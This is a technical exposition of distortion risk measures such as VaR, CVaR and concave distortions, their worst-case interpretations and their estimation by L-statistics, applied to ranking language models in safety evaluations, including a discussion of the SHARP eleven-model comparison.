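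Statisticians describe such changes with the convex order. Y is above X in this order if the expected value of φ(Y) is at least that of φ(X) for every convex function φ. For two lists of equally likely losses, this means you can turn X into Y by repeatedly taking some loss from a better output and adding it to a worse one. Wang and colleagues prove that a distortion risk measure never falls under such changes if and only if g is concave, which is also the condition for subadditivity.

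The result also explains why averaging the responses to each prompt lowered CVaR from 0.75 to 0.45 in an earlier example. Averaging evens out the losses, which moves them down the convex order, so it cannot raise any concave measure. VaR can rise or fall. Suppose five prompts have two responses each, and two responses to different prompts fail with loss 1 while the rest have loss 0. Averaging by prompt then raises VaR at 0.8 from 0 to 0.5.

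### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR also has an interpretation in terms of deployment. Embrechts and Wang prove that

CVaR at level β = the largest expected loss under any reweighting of the outcomes that multiplies no probability by more than 1/(1 − β)

At level 0.8, the reweighting can multiply an output's probability by at most 5. Each of the ten outputs in the sample has probability 0.1, so its new probability can be at most 0.5. The expected loss is highest when the two worst outputs get 0.5 each, which makes it (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. At level 0.75, the maximum factor is 4. The two worst outputs then get 0.4 each and the third worst gets the remaining 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.68, which matches the direct calculation.

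At level 0.9 the factor is 10. CVaR is therefore an upper limit on the expected loss in any deployment where no kind of case is more than ten times as common as in the test. To see how this works, suppose a test has three kinds of prompt and, for simplicity, every output of one kind has the same loss:

| Kind of prompt | Loss | Share in test | Share in one deployment | Share in worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
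| Everyday | 0.02 | 90% | 72% | 0% |
| Medical | 0.10 | 8% | 8% | 80% |
| Self-harm | 0.50 | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected loss | | 0.036 | 0.122 | 0.18 |

The CVaR at level 0.9 is 0.18, the expected loss in the last column. In the deployment shown, self-harm prompts are ten times as common as in the test. The expected loss more than triples but stays below the limit. The worst case has no everyday prompts, which is unrealistic for a general chatbot, so the limit may be much too pessimistic.

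The factor has to hold for every set of cases, including those the evaluator never labelled. If medical prompts become five times as common but overdose questions within that group become a hundred times as common, CVaR at 0.9 is no longer a guaranteed limit. The loss for a given case must also stay the same, so the guarantee no longer holds if the developer changes the model.

Embrechts and Wang give a closely related formula and connect it with stress testing. CVaR at 0.9 is at least as large as the average loss in any group of cases that makes up a tenth or more of the test. An evaluator can therefore use this one number as an upper bound on the average loss in every such group, without deciding in advance which groups matter. The average loss in a smaller group can be higher.

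A higher level covers larger shifts. Embrechts and Wang report that regulators typically use levels between 0.95 and 0.999, and that calculations of economic capital use 0.9997, which corresponds to a factor of about 3,300. An evaluator could choose β by deciding how much more common a dangerous kind of request might become. But at 0.9997 the measure depends only on the worst three outputs in ten thousand.

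Other concave distortion functions also have a worst-case reading, in which the limit on how much more common a kind of case can become depends on how rare it is in the test. The measure is the largest expected loss among distributions in which every set of cases with probability u in the test has probability at most g(u). If g(u) = √u, for example, a kind of case that makes up 1 per cent of the test can make up as much as 10 per cent of the deployment. VaR has no such reading, because the largest expected loss over any set of distributions is subadditive and VaR is not.

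### Cases absent from the test

If a test contains only English prompts, no reweighting of it can represent a deployment in which some users write in Swahili. Swahili prompts have probability zero in the test, and multiplying zero by ten still gives zero. CVaR at 0.9 on the test could be 0.01 while every Swahili answer in deployment has a loss of 1.

Choosing a different distortion function g doesn't help. *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures* (Kusuoka, 2001) cites a theorem by Freddy Delbaen that any coherent risk measure with a mild continuity property is the largest expected loss over some set of distributions. Every distribution in that set gives zero probability to any event that has zero probability under the original distribution. Even a g that puts weight on the single worst loss takes that loss from the test distribution.

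An evaluator can still allow for new cases by making a separate assumption about how common they are. If they make up at most a share ε of the deployment, losses never exceed 1, and the remaining cases respect the factor of 10, then

expected loss in deployment ≤ (1 − ε) × CVaR at 0.9 + ε

With the CVaR of 0.18 from the example and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.221. The value of ε has to come from knowledge of the users, since the test scores contain no information about it.

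These cases differ from ones that the test could have produced but the sample happened to miss. The missed cases have some probability in the test distribution, so the true CVaR accounts for them even if an estimate from a few hundred scores doesn't.

### Concave distortions as mixtures of CVaRs

Every concave distortion risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, counting expected loss as CVaR at level 0 and the worst loss as CVaR at level 1. An example with four equally likely losses shows how to find the weight on each CVaR. Let the losses be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and let the measure give them weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so that it equals 0.59.

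1. All four outputs have a weight of at least 0.1. This common part adds up to 0.4, so expected loss has a share of 0.4 in the mixture.
2. The weight rises by 0.2 at the third output and stays at least that high for the fourth. This adds 0.2 twice, so the average of the two worst losses has a share of 0.4.
3. The weight rises by another 0.2 at the fourth output, so the worst loss has a share of 0.2.

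The mixture is 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.59, as before. If the weights decreased at any point, one of the shares would be negative.

If a weight curve w(p) rises by c at level β, CVaR at that level has a share of c × (1 − β) in the mixture. The weight at p = 0 is the share of expected loss. The dual-power transform with k = 2 has w(p) = 2p, so its shares have density 2(1 − β). CVaRs at levels above 0.9 make up only 1 per cent of that mixture, compared with about 16 per cent for √u. Under the worst-case reading, the shares show how much the evaluator cares about each size of shift in deployment.

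Kusuoka proved the harder converse, that a measure satisfying certain axioms must be a mixture of this kind. His theorem requires that

- losses are bounded and the probability space is non-atomic, which means that any event with positive probability contains events of every smaller probability;
- the measure is coherent, depends only on the distribution of the loss and is additive for comonotonic losses;
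- the measure has the Fatou property: if bounded losses converge to a limit, the measure of the limit is no higher than the lower limit of their measures.

Under these conditions the mixture is unique. Without comonotonic additivity, the measure is instead the largest value over a set of mixtures. Wang and colleagues later extended the representation to unbounded losses.

A finite list of test cases is not a non-atomic space, and *Kusuoka representations of coherent risk measures in general probability spaces* (2015) notes that the representation doesn't always exist when single cases have positive probability. Suppose there are two cases, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. Different assignments of losses to them always have different distributions, so every measure depends only on the distribution. One such measure is the loss in the likelier case. It is coherent, but it can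 be below the expected loss, and a mixture of CVaRs never is. For finitely many cases with equal probabilities, Uğurlu (2014), in *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces*, gives a complete characterisation that again uses CVaR. An evaluator who starts with a concave g doesn't need any of these conditions, because the shape of g alone determines the mixture.

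### Does pooling matter for separate outputs?

The original argument for subadditivity is about capital. Dhaene and colleagues explain that if two insurers merge and keep all their capital, one's gains can cover the other's losses, so the total uncovered loss can't rise. A regulator can therefore let the merged company hold somewhat less capital than the two held separately.

Dhaene and colleagues also show that this reduction can go too far. In their example, two portfolios each need capital of 0.925 under CVaR at level 0.85. Merging them lowers the total requirement from 1.85 to 1.8 but raises the expected uncovered loss from about 0.006 to 0.01. A merger can also spread one company's failure to the other. They conclude that no single set of axioms is best and that "context matters".

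For a language model, pooling is a weak reason to want subadditivity. A harmless answer to one user doesn't compensate another user whose address the model disclosed, and there is no shared capital to pay for the harm. Measuring pooled outputs can also hide a problem. If each output has an independent 1 per cent chance of a failure with loss 1, CVaR at 0.9 is 0.10 for a single output but 0.03 for the average of a hundred, even though the users are no safer.

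Pooling does matter to a company that pays compensation for all its model's errors, because it cares about the total. Subadditivity is also useful when one output can cause several kinds of harm, because separate teams can add their results to get an upper limit on the combined risk. But for most evaluations there are two better reasons to choose a concave g, and neither requires pooling outputs. Moving harm into the tail never improves the score, and the measure has a worst-case interpretation.

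A drawback of a concave g is that, unlike VaR or a band of quantiles, it can't leave out the highest scores, even when they are probably the judge's mistakes.

Dhaene and colleagues defend VaR for a different purpose. Suppose each unit of capital costs ε and the regulator wants to minimise the total cost of capital plus the expected loss it doesn't cover. The best amount of capital is VaR at level 1 − ε, and the minimised sum is ε times CVaR at that level. They stress that VaR sets the amount of capital here and doesn't measure the risk. A safety evaluation has no capital reserve to set, so this defence doesn't support using VaR to compare models.

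## When the ranking differs from expected loss

Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two chatbots. Model A is slightly rude in half of its outputs, with a loss of 0.2 each. Model B gives dangerous medical advice in 8 per cent of its outputs, with a loss of 1 each. All other outputs from both models have zero loss.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.10 | 0.08 | B |
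| VaR at 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | B |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | A |
| √u | 0.141 | 0.283 | A |
| Dual power, k = 2 | 0.150 | 0.154 | A |

B's VaR at 0.9 is zero because 92 per cent of its outputs are harmless. The worst tenth of its outputs is made up of the 8 per cent with a loss of 1 and another 2 per cent with no loss, so its CVaR at the same level is 0.8.

For any distortion function g, A's measure is 0.2 × g(0.5) and B's is g(0.08), so A is better whenever g(0.08) is more than a fifth of g(0.5). Little distortion is needed for this. Raising u to any exponent below about 0.88 is enough, including the 0.81 that Shaun Wang used in his insurance test. So is a mixture of 96 per cent expected loss and 4 per cent CVaR at 0.9.

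The ranking also depends on the level. B has the lower CVaR at every level below 0.6, and A does at every level above it. The VaR ranking reverses at 0.92, so an evaluator who used VaR at 0.95 instead of 0.9 would choose the other model.

Every concave distortion risk measure is a mixture of CVaRs, so if one model's CVaR is no higher than the other's at every level, that model is at least as good under all concave measures, including expected loss. If the two CVaR curves cross, as they do here at 0.6, some concave measures will rank the models differently.

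### Pass-or-fail scores

When every loss is either 0 (pass) or 1 (fail), no choice of g can reverse a ranking by failure rate. The measure is then g(q), where q is the failure rate, and because g never decreases, a model with a lower q can't have a higher g(q).

The two models can still tie if g is flat between their failure rates. Under VaR at 0.9, failure rates of 3 and 8 per cent both give 0. Under CVaR at 0.9, failure rates of 15 and 40 per cent both give 1. A strictly increasing g, such as √u, ranks models exactly as the failure rate does.

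The same is true if every failure has some other fixed loss c, since the measure is then c × g(q). A reversal can occur only if failures have different losses. The three different scores that models A and B have between them (0, 0.2 and 1) are enough to produce one.

If an evaluator converts graded losses to pass or fail, the ranking of A and B depends on the cut-off instead of g. When any loss above 0.1 counts as a failure, A fails on 50 per cent of outputs and B on 8 per cent, so no g can rank A ahead. If the cut-off is raised to 0.5, A never fails, and no g can rank B ahead.

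### The case for expected loss

The losses from a widely used model add up over many outputs. Suppose B produces a million outputs and each fails independently with probability 0.08. The total harm is then the number of failures, which averages 80,000 with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 271. This total is nearly normally distributed, and the worst 5 per cent of a normal distribution has a mean 2.06 standard deviations above the overall mean. B's worst 5 per cent of totals therefore average about 80,560, only 0.7 per cent above the overall mean.

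A's total harm averages 100,000 units. Even in its worst 5 per cent of cases, B does over 19,000 units less harm than that. CVaR at 0.95 ranks A as much safer when applied to single outputs, but B as much safer when applied to the total. With CVaR at 0.9, the ranking switches at roughly 250 outputs.

This is also true of other distortion risk measures. As the number of independent outputs grows, the average loss per output converges to the expected loss μ. The probability that the average exceeds x goes to 1 for every x below μ and to 0 for every x above it. If g is continuous at 0 and at 1, the distorted probabilities have the same limits, so the risk measure, which is the area under them, approaches μ. VaR meets this condition even though its distortion function has a jump. A measure that puts a fixed weight on the worst possible loss doesn't, because the worst possible total is always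 a million failures.

Philosophers know a version of this argument from a story told by the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Thoma (2019) explains in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that the hundred bets have an expected return of $5,000 and less than a 0.5 per cent chance of an overall loss.

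Thoma applies the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, in which a function r distorts the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. With r(x) = x², which for losses is the dual-power transform with k = 2, a single bet is worth −$25 and a series of a hundred is worth $4,004.56. A person with this attitude and no other reason for caution would accept any series of three or more bets.

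Rank-weighted theories can explain why the colleague's two answers are reasonable, which seems to support them. But Thoma points out that people who meet risks one at a time still face the whole series over their lives. If the colleague judges each bet alone, he rejects all hundred and loses an almost certain gain. If he plans for the series and keeps to the plan, he accepts them all and behaves almost as if he were maximising expected utility. In the same way, a developer who picked A because it has a lower CVaR per output would cause about 100,000 units of harm instead of 80,000.

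Some philosophers doubt that keeping to such a plan is rational, since it can require a person to take a bet they would reject at the time. This objection hardly applies to a developer, who makes a single decision when releasing one model for all million outputs.

Philosophers find long-run arguments less persuasive than they once did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) connects this change with the view that utility only represents preferences. On that view, utility isn't a real quantity that accumulates. Harm to users does accumulate, so long-run arguments are stronger for losses that measure harm than for utility in general.

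### When losses don't average out

Thoma notes that the bets are independent in two ways: winning one doesn't make winning the next more likely, and it doesn't change how much the next is worth. Model failures often aren't independent in the first way, because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) can spread online, or a faulty update can affect every user at once.

Suppose B's failure rate is 4 per cent in nine deployments out of ten and 44 per cent in the tenth, when a jailbreak spreads. A randomly chosen output still fails with probability 0.08, and the total still averages 80,000. But the mean of the worst 5 per cent of totals is now about 440,000, which is 5.5 times the average, and that ratio stays about the same if B produces more outputs. Much weaker dependence also has a large effect. If the failures of any two outputs have a correlation of 0.01, the standard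 deviation of the total rises from 271 to about 27,000.

The CVaR of single outputs doesn't detect this problem because it depends only on the distribution of one output's loss. For B, it is 0.8 at level 0.9 whether or not the failures are independent. An evaluator worried about a common cause should apply a tail measure to the total harm of a deployment. That requires some estimate of how failures occur together, which a test of separate prompts doesn't provide.

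Total loss also doesn't show how the harm is distributed among users. Suppose 10,000 people make a hundred requests each, and B's failures are independent. The average user has a total loss of 8 with B and 10 with A, but the tenth of users with the largest losses average 13.1 with B and 11.8 with A. This is because a hundred requests are too few for one person's losses to even out, even though a million are enough for the company's losses to do so.

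The contrast is much greater if B always fails for the same 8 per cent of users, perhaps because they write in a dialect that the model misunderstands. Those 800 people then have a loss of 100 each and everyone else has none, so the total is still 80,000. Someone who cares only about total harm will still choose B, but someone who gives priority to the worst-off has a reason to prefer A. The evaluator should then measure the tail over users rather than outputs.

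Measuring loss per user instead of per output can also reverse a ranking based on pass-or-fail scores. If A fails on a fifth of the requests from half its users, and B fails on every request from 8 per cent of its users, their failure rates are 10 and 8 per cent. No g can rank A ahead when loss is measured per output. But if each user's loss is the share of their requests that failed, the losses match those in the first table, and CVaR at 0.9 is lower for A.

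The evaluator may also be wrong about the mix of prompts. Suppose B fails only on medical questions, which make up 8 per cent of the test but 12 per cent of real use. B's expected loss in deployment is then 0.12, so if A's stays at 0.10, A is better even by expected loss. An error like this affects all million outputs in the same direction, so it doesn't average out. If the losses for each kind of prompt stay fixed, a change in the mix could raise B's expected loss to 1, but A's to no more than 0.2. CVaR reflects that difference because it is the highest expected loss that a limited change in the mix can produce. If the evaluator knows the real mix, it is better to reweight the test to match it and use expected loss.

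Finally, a scale that stops at 1 can give a catastrophe the same score as a much smaller harm. Advice that injures one person and advice that helps someone poison a hundred might both score 1. If one in a thousand of B's failures is a thousand times as bad as the rest, B's true total averages about 160,000, which is twice the total calculated from the scores and well above A's 100,000. A tail measure can't correct this, because all of B's failures still have the same score. The evaluator needs a scale that separates such harms, and expected loss on that scale may already lead to the cautious choice.

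### Changing the weights or changing the scale

An evaluator can also express caution through expected utility theory, which rescales the losses instead of changing their weights as Yaari's dual theory does. The evaluator replaces each loss x with v(x), where v gets steeper as x increases, and then takes the plain average. With v(x) = x², A scores 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 and B scores 0.08, so A is better.

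Distorting probabilities and transforming losses can produce the same ranking. If a model has a loss of x with probability p and no loss otherwise, the distortion √u gives a score of x√p, and the expected squared loss is x²p. The second number is the square of the first, so both methods rank all models of this kind identically. More generally, raising probabilities to the power a ranks these models the same way as raising losses to the power 1/a.

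People can be cautious for different reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two coffee drinkers. Both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of none or two. One can't tolerate a second cup, so it has little value for her. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but cares more about having a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory represents both preferences with the same curved utility scale, while rank-weighted theories can distinguish them.

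The approaches also respond differently when something irrelevant to both models changes. Suppose the developer adds a filter that gives a harmless reply to 80 per cent of requests, chosen at random, and the chosen model handles the rest:

| Measure | A with filter | B with filter | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.020 | 0.016 | B, as before |
| Mean squared loss | 0.004 | 0.016 | A, as before |
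| CVaR at 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.16 | B, not A |

The CVaR ranking reverses although neither model has changed. An evaluator could cause the same reversal by padding a test with easy prompts. The independence axiom of expected utility theory rules this out, because it requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which one is better. Every distortion risk measure except expected loss violates the axiom for some set of losses.

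People have long disagreed about whether this is a defect. In the Allais paradox, a person makes two choices. The first is between a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most people choose the chance of $5 million in the first case and the certain $1 million in the second, which violates independence. Defenders of rank-weighted theories regard these choices as reasonable. Some defenders of expected utility reply that getting nothing in the second gamble is worse than simply getting nothing, because it includes regret at having given up a certain $1 million.

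The defence may also depend on considering each gamble on its own. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) found that one natural way of describing the Allais gambles in the context of a person's whole life made Buchak's model risk-seeking instead of risk-averse.

The approaches differ mainly in the judgements they require from an evaluator. To rescale severity, the evaluator must decide how many of A's rude replies are as bad as one of B's dangerous ones. A produces 6.25 rude replies for every dangerous reply from B (0.5 divided by 0.08), so A does less harm if a dangerous reply is more than 6.25 times as bad as a rude one. The original scale puts this ratio at 5. Experts can discuss the ratio by looking at actual outputs, and once they settle on a value, it applies to every model and test.

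An evaluator who uses a distortion risk measure still has to make this judgement, because CVaR and most other such measures average the losses. The evaluator must also choose the distortion function g and decide which outputs to rank together. These extra choices are worth making when the evaluator is worried about a change in the mix of prompts or about the worst-off users, but they are a poor substitute for a severity scale that reflects real harm.

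Severity scales are also a limited way to express caution. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone who maximises expected utility rejects an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, they must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all. So a utility curve that explains modest caution over small sums implies absurd caution over large ones. It is therefore safer to use the severity scale only for how bad an output is, and to express other reasons for caution separately.

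Evaluators can combine a steeper scale with a distortion function, as Quiggin's theory does, but they may then count the same concern twice. If the scale already makes one catastrophe as bad as a thousand minor harms, they need a reason other than the severity of catastrophes to apply CVaR as well.

### SHARP: eleven language models compared

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) shows how often the choice of measure changes the ranking in a real evaluation. It compared eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, some from BBQ, an established test of social bias. Each model answered each prompt once. Three automatic judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored the answers without being told which model had written them, though two of the judges were also among the eleven models.

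The judges assessed four kinds of harm: bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. For each kind, the method combines the three judges' assessments into a score h between 0 and 1, using a formula that leans towards the most severe judge. It then combines the four scores into one:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

Many of the worst answers had an H close to 1, which made the models' tails hard to tell apart. Abhishek and colleagues therefore used the "log-risk", L = −log(1 − H), with a tiny constant added to avoid log(0). This changes the scale in the way just described. An answer with H = 0.99 has a log-risk of 4.6, twice that of an answer with H = 0.9. Their main measure is the CVaR of log-risk at level 0.95, so SHARP uses both a steeper scale and heavier weights on the tail.

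| Model | Mean H | Mean log-risk | CVaR of log-risk at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.101 | 0.157 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.202 | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.212 | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.232 | 0.560 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.252 | 0.589 | 3.895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 0.747 | 4.519 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.405 | 1.209 | 5.286 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.434 | 1.296 | 5.735 |
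| Mistral Large | 0.413 | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.554 | 1.968 | 7.934 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.612 | 2.154 | 8.397 |

The mean and the CVaR of log-risk rank the models in almost the same order. Only one of the 55 pairs changes places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher CVaR. This could affect a decision, since Abhishek and colleagues propose excluding any model whose CVaR exceeds a fixed limit. A limit of 3.6 would exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not Gemini 1.5 Pro, and no limit on the mean could do that.

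The evidence for this reversal is weak. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for CVaR run from 3.15 to 3.83 for Gemini and from 3.30 to 4.25 for Claude, and the intervals for the means overlap almost completely. These overlaps are a reason not to rely on the order, though they don't prove that the two models are equal, particularly when both answered the same prompts.

SHARP's example of a "decision flip" is a different pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, but these two rank seventh and eighth by both measures, so their order doesn't change. The abstract reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but in the table, whenever one model's CVaR is more than twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. Across all eleven models, the mean varies by a factor of almost 14 and CVaR by a factor of 5.

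Other choices changed the order at least as much. Moving the CVaR level from 0.95 to 0.90 or 0.975 also appears, from the rank correlations, to have reversed one pair. Leaving out either the Claude or the Gemini judge reversed three. Taking the logarithm is enough to swap DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large, because Mistral Large has the lower mean H but the higher mean log-risk. Abhishek and colleagues treat their scores as meaningful only for ordering answers by harm, but means and CVaRs also depend on the distances between scores. The swap shows that these distances can affect the ranking of models.

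CVaR can still be useful even though it agreed closely with the mean. In this test, models that did worse on average generally also did worse in the tail, unlike models A and B. All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025, and the prompts are mostly in English and concern social harms. Models whose rare failures differ in kind from their common ones could produce more reversals. The ranking also depends on the prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 25.8 per cent of the variance in log-risk, compared with 13.9 per cent for differences between models.

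## L-statistics: estimating the measure from sorted losses

So far we have treated the ten losses in the running example as the entire distribution. In practice they would come from a random sample of a much larger population of outputs. Figures such as the CVaR of 0.75 at level 0.8 would then be estimates, and another ten outputs would give different estimates.

### Putting the sample into the definition

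Let F_n(x) be the share of the n scored losses that are at most x. The usual estimator puts F_n into the definition in place of the unknown F:

estimate = ∫₀^∞ g(1 − F_n(x)) dx

To turn this into a sum, sort the losses from x₍₁₎, the smallest, to x₍ₙ₎, the largest. The quantile function of the sample equals x₍ᵢ₎ for every p above (i − 1)/n and up to i/n, so the i-th smallest loss gets all the weight that w puts on that interval. Since w(p) = g′(1 − p), integrating over the interval gives

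weight on x₍ᵢ₎ = g((n − i + 1)/n) − g((n − i)/n)

Statisticians call the sorted values order statistics and a weighted sum of them an L-statistic (L for "linear"). For n = 10 and g(u) = √u, the formula gives the ten weights calculated earlier, from 0.051 to 0.316. The weights depend only on n and g, so an evaluator can calculate them before anyone scores an output.

For expected loss, every weight is 1/n. For CVaR, the n(1 − β) largest losses get equal weight and the rest get none. If n(1 − β) is 1 or less, the estimate is the largest loss in the sample. At β = 0.9997, the level mentioned earlier for economic capital, this happens for any test with up to 3,333 outputs.

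*Empirical Estimation of Risk Measures and Related Quantities* (Jones and Zitikis, 2003) rewrites risk measures based on distorted probabilities in an alternative form and proposes empirical estimators for them. Later researchers built on that work to develop statistical inference for distortion risk measures. The empirical estimate is the distortion risk measure of the sample, so it keeps the advantages of a concave g. For example, moving harm into the tail of the test scores can't lower it. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (2025) proves a converse, that a coherent estimator which ignores the order of the data and is additive for comonotonic samples must be an L-statistic whose weights never fall as outcomes get worse.

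### From Mosteller to Stigler

Chen and colleagues trace L-statistics to a 1946 paper by Frederick Mosteller, *On Some Useful "Inefficient" Statistics*. An estimator is inefficient if it varies more from sample to sample than the best one available. Familiar L-statistics include the sample quantile and the trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest values before averaging.

To attach a margin of error to such an estimate, statisticians needed to know its distribution in large samples. This is hard to derive because the sorted values depend on one another even when the original losses are independent. Stigler (1969), in *Linear Functions of Order Statistics*, proved that the distribution is approximately normal when the extremes have no weight, and gave conditions for including them. Shorack (1972), in *Functions of Order Statistics*, showed that the distribution of the data can have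 jumps if the weights are smooth, but has to meet further restrictions if the weights are general.

Stigler (1974), in *Linear Functions of Order Statistics with Smooth Weight Functions*, gave the theorem that later work built on and an example in which normality fails because the weights are discontinuous. The example matters here because the weight function for CVaR jumps at level β.

### Why the estimate is approximately normal

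The argument turns the error of a sorted-data estimate into an ordinary average:

1. At any fixed x, F_n(x) is the average of n yes-or-no values, one for each loss. Its error, F_n(x) − F(x), is zero on average and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
2. A small error in F_n(x) changes g(1 − F_n(x)) by about −w(F(x)) × (F_n(x) − F(x)), because w(F(x)) is the slope of g at 1 − F(x).
3. Define h(t) as the integral of w(F(x)) from x = 0 to x = t. Adding up the errors over all x shows that the estimate differs from the true measure by approximately the average of h(X₁), …, h(Xₙ) minus the expected value of h(X).
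4. These n terms are independent if the losses are, so the central limit theorem applies.

The estimate is therefore approximately normal, with a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples) of σ/√n. Here σ² is the variance of h(X), or equivalently

σ² = ∫∫ w(F(x)) w(F(y)) [F(min(x, y)) − F(x)F(y)] dx dy

The bracket is the covariance between the events "the loss is at most x" and "the loss is at most y". The two weights determine how much each region of the loss scale contributes to the result.

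Chen and colleagues state the theorem for language model losses under three conditions:

- the losses lie between fixed finite limits;
- F is continuous and strictly increasing, which rules out tied scores and gaps between possible scores;
- w is bounded, and continuous at F(x) for almost every x.

The last condition allows the jump in CVaR's weights, provided that F equals β at a single loss rather than over an interval. The theorem still applies when the evaluator replaces F with F_n in the formula for σ², so it can be used in practice.

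The function h makes σ easy to calculate. For expected loss, h(t) = t, and σ is the ordinary standard deviation. For CVaR, h(t) is zero up to the VaR and (t − VaR)/(1 − β) above it. In the sample, the two largest losses become (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1 and (0.9 − 0.4)/0.2 = 2.5, and the other eight become 0. The variance of these ten values is 0.60, so the standard error is √(0.60/10), or about 0.25.

| Measure | Estimate | σ² | Standard error |
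|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Dual power, k = 2 | 0.397 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| √u | 0.448 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| CVaR at 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

CVaR's standard error is almost three times that of the mean. Two standard errors above the CVaR estimate is about 1.24, but the loss scale stops at 1, so the normal approximation is clearly poor with ten outputs. The standard error for √u is too low, because its weights grow steeply in the top tenth of the distribution and the sample contains only one loss from there.

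The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be. Helmers (1977), in *The Order of the Normal Approximation for Linear Combinations of Order Statistics*, proved that the approximation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the weights are smooth and the tails are not too heavy, so halving the error takes four times as many outputs. CVaR's weights don't meet the smoothness condition. With 200 losses, Shi and colleagues found that bounds on CVaR based on this approximation held in only about 84 per cent of repetitions, which they count as a failure.

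Independence is also an assumption. Tsukahara (2014), in *Estimation of Distortion Risk Measures*, proved that the estimator is consistent (it converges to the true value) and asymptotically normal even when successive observations are weakly dependent, as in financial time series. The variance must then include the covariances between observations, and Tsukahara gives an estimator for this variance. In a language model test, dependence usually comes from sampling several responses to one prompt. Suppose the ten losses came from five prompts with two responses each, and the two worst losses came from the same prompt. Averaging h within each prompt and treating the prompts as the independent units raises the standard error of CVaR from 0.25 to 0.31.

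### Why VaR needs a density

The h method doesn't work for VaR, whose weight is a spike. For a smooth distribution with density f, the variance is instead

σ² = β(1 − β) / f(VaR)²

The density f(x) is the slope of F at x. If 1 per cent of outputs have losses within an interval of width 0.01, the density there is about 1. Random sampling makes the share of scored outputs below the true VaR differ from β, and dividing this difference by the slope of F gives the approximate error in the VaR estimate. Where few outputs have losses near the quantile, F is almost flat, so a small error in the share becomes a large error in the estimate. With 1,000 scores and β = 0.9, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.01 if the density at the quantile is 1, but about 0.09 if it is 0.1.

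A density is hard to estimate from a few scores. Chen and colleagues therefore use the bootstrap for VaR, with 1,000 resamples.

CVaR uses the same quantile as its cut-off, so it might seem to have the same problem. But an error in the cut-off hardly affects CVaR, because it only decides whether outputs very close to the cut-off count as part of the tail. Gribkova, Wang and Zitikis (2025), in *Fundamentals of non-parametric statistical inference for integrated quantiles*, make this exact. The error in the integral of the quantiles above β is an ordinary average minus a remainder, and the remainder is at most

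|error in the quantile| × (largest error in F_n at any x)

When the quantile is well behaved, both factors shrink like 1/√n, so their product shrinks like 1/n and soon becomes negligible. No density appears in the result. Gribkova and colleagues point out that researchers often derive results for integrated quantiles from results for single quantiles, which brings in unnecessary assumptions about densities. Chen and colleagues do this in the appendix to their preprint. They assume a density bounded away from zero, and the density then cancels when they change the variable of integration.

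### An error in a printed variance formula

In practice the evaluator calculates the double integral as a sum. F_n is constant between neighbouring losses, so the integral is exactly

σ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ w(i/n) w(j/n) [min(i, j)/n − ij/n²] × (x₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − x₍ᵢ₎) × (x₍ⱼ₊₁₎ − x₍ⱼ₎)

with i and j running from 1 to n − 1. The February 2025 preprint by Chen and colleagues gives the correct integral, but the sum that it presents as equivalent has 1/n² in place of the two gaps between successive losses. The step-by-step algorithm in the preprint refers to that sum.

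For CVaR at 0.8, only the gaps above the eighth and ninth losses matter, and they measure 0.2 and 0.3:

| i, j | w × w | Bracket | Product of gaps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.1600 |
| 9, 9 | 25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.2025 |
| 8, 9 and 9, 8 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 2 × 0.12 |
| Total | | | | 0.6025 |

The printed sum replaces every product of gaps with 1/100 and gives 0.10, so the standard error comes out as 0.10 instead of 0.25. It would give 0.10 for any ten losses, even identical ones. Doubling every loss reveals the error, because doubling should multiply the variance by four but leaves the printed sum unchanged.

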